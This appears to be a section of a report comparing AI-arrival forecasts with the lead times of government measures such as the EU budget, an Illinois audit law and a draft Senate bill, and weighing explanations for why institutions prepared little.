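### How long government measures take

The European Union sets its main budget for seven years at a time. In May 2025, European Commission President von der Leyen said that officials negotiating the current budget in 2019 and 2020 had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026 (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). Officials had allocated 90% of the budget from the start, and less than 4% was flexible.

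A central date near 2050 was common at the time, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had also put a 10% chance on machines being able to do every task by 2025, in the middle of the budget period. Von der Leyen did not say where the 2050 date came from or how likely anyone thought earlier dates were, so it isn't clear whether officials ignored the early tail or expected AI later than they should have.

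The assumption about AI probably didn't cause the budget's rigidity either. Von der Leyen wanted more flexibility for wars, trade disputes and floods as well, and if officials couldn't use the budget to respond to a flood, they would have been slow to use it to respond to AI, whatever they had expected. She also said EU investments take years to reach the people they are meant for.

American legislation on advanced AI also has long lead times. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the US Senate, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, according to *The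 strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. If the draft became law in mid-2027, those measures would start around January 2029.

Whether that is soon enough depends heavily on the forecast. For each forecast, the table gives the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 25% (the early quartile) and the chance of arrival before 2029. The last two rows are partly illustrative, because they rely on smooth curves drawn through the stated dates.

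| Forecast | Early quartile | Chance before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Before 2028 | More than 35% to 65%, depending on the author |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | About 2028 | 28% |
| Ord, 2026 | About 2032 | About 10% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Early 2040s | Under 1% |

Forethought derives Kokotajlo's 28% from his distribution. It is the chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The forecasts are also for different milestones, and LEAP's is especially demanding. Lifland and colleagues' figures assume no major deliberate slowdown, but a strong law might cause one.

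Eighteen months is a reasonable time to write rules and train evaluators if the LEAP experts' dates are right, but the Senate measures have more than a one-in-four chance of starting too late if Kokotajlo's are. The interval between the Illinois audits matters as well as their start date. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to guide decisions if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

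A late start date for audits doesn't prove that legislators thought early arrival unlikely. Auditors need time to develop standards and hire competent people, without whom an audit would achieve little. Companies also usually begin preparing before a law applies to them.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments make contingency plans for early arrival, as military planners do for a war they consider unlikely, and decide in advance which events would make them reassess. Such events would include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. There may be too little time after such an event to write rules and train staff, so governments would have to do both beforehand and leave only bringing the rules into force until the event occurs.

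### Why preparation was thin

Several explanations predict thin preparation, but they predict different signs of it.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of early arrival | Planners turn down early measures because they expect AI later | The White House in 2016 |
| Limited capacity to spend well | Money is available, but staff and good projects are not | Open Philanthropy before 2025 |
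| Commercial incentives | Safety teams lose resources to products even when leaders expect AI soon | OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 |
| Politics | Measures have supporters but fail, or take effect late | California's AI safety bill in 2024 |

Berger describes how California's legislature passed a bill that would have made AI developers assess the risks of their models and protected employees who reported problems, but the governor vetoed it. Berger was also surprised by the strength of a new organised lobby against AI safety regulation, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and provoked some of the opposition. Most of California's legislators supported the bill, so low probabilities of early arrival can't be the whole reason it failed, though they may have made the veto easier.

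Competition can also lead people who expect very rapid progress to do things they have doubts about. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the forefront, though he doesn't necessarily think researchers collectively should speed up the field. Assigning a higher probability to early arrival wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving each company another reason to hurry.

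Another explanation, from Sarma and colleagues, is that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date learns nothing about whether an audit law would help. If this is right, decision-makers would need forecasts of what would happen under different policies as well as a better estimate of the early tail.

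Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stated that powerful AI might come within a couple of decades or less, and all three made plans specifically for it. The White House in 2016 and the EU's budget negotiators expected it much later, and neither made it a main concern. This is what one would expect if beliefs about timing determine whether anyone prepares. But with only five cases, three of which prepared, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. (This is an illustration that treats the cases as independent.)

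A more serious difficulty is that the three organisations that prepared are a funder and two developers with a special interest in AI, while the two that didn't are governments responsible for everything from farming to defence. That could entirely explain why their plans differed. Plans may also influence beliefs. Karnofsky relied heavily on a few friends who worked in AI, and acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Hobbhahn notes that AI companies have some incentive to exaggerate what their systems will soon be able to do, although some people who have left these companies still expect AGI soon.

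The planners' own accounts of their reasoning are better evidence. Karnofsky stated in advance that a lower probability would have meant a lower priority, and Shah and colleagues explained that they favoured quick measures because transformative AI might arrive by 2030. In both cases, the early tail affected whether an organisation started work and what kind of work it chose. It had less influence on how much work followed, which depended on hiring at Open Philanthropy and on who controlled the computing budget at OpenAI.

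None of these cases shows how much preparation would have been enough. Berger had the benefit of hindsight when he called his organisation's spending too slow. A stronger test would use internal records of the safety projects that funders and governments turned down, including the reasons and arrival probabilities that decision-makers wrote down at the time. If low probabilities were the main cause of the rejections, most of the rejected projects should have been worth funding at a probability of 10% but not at 1%.
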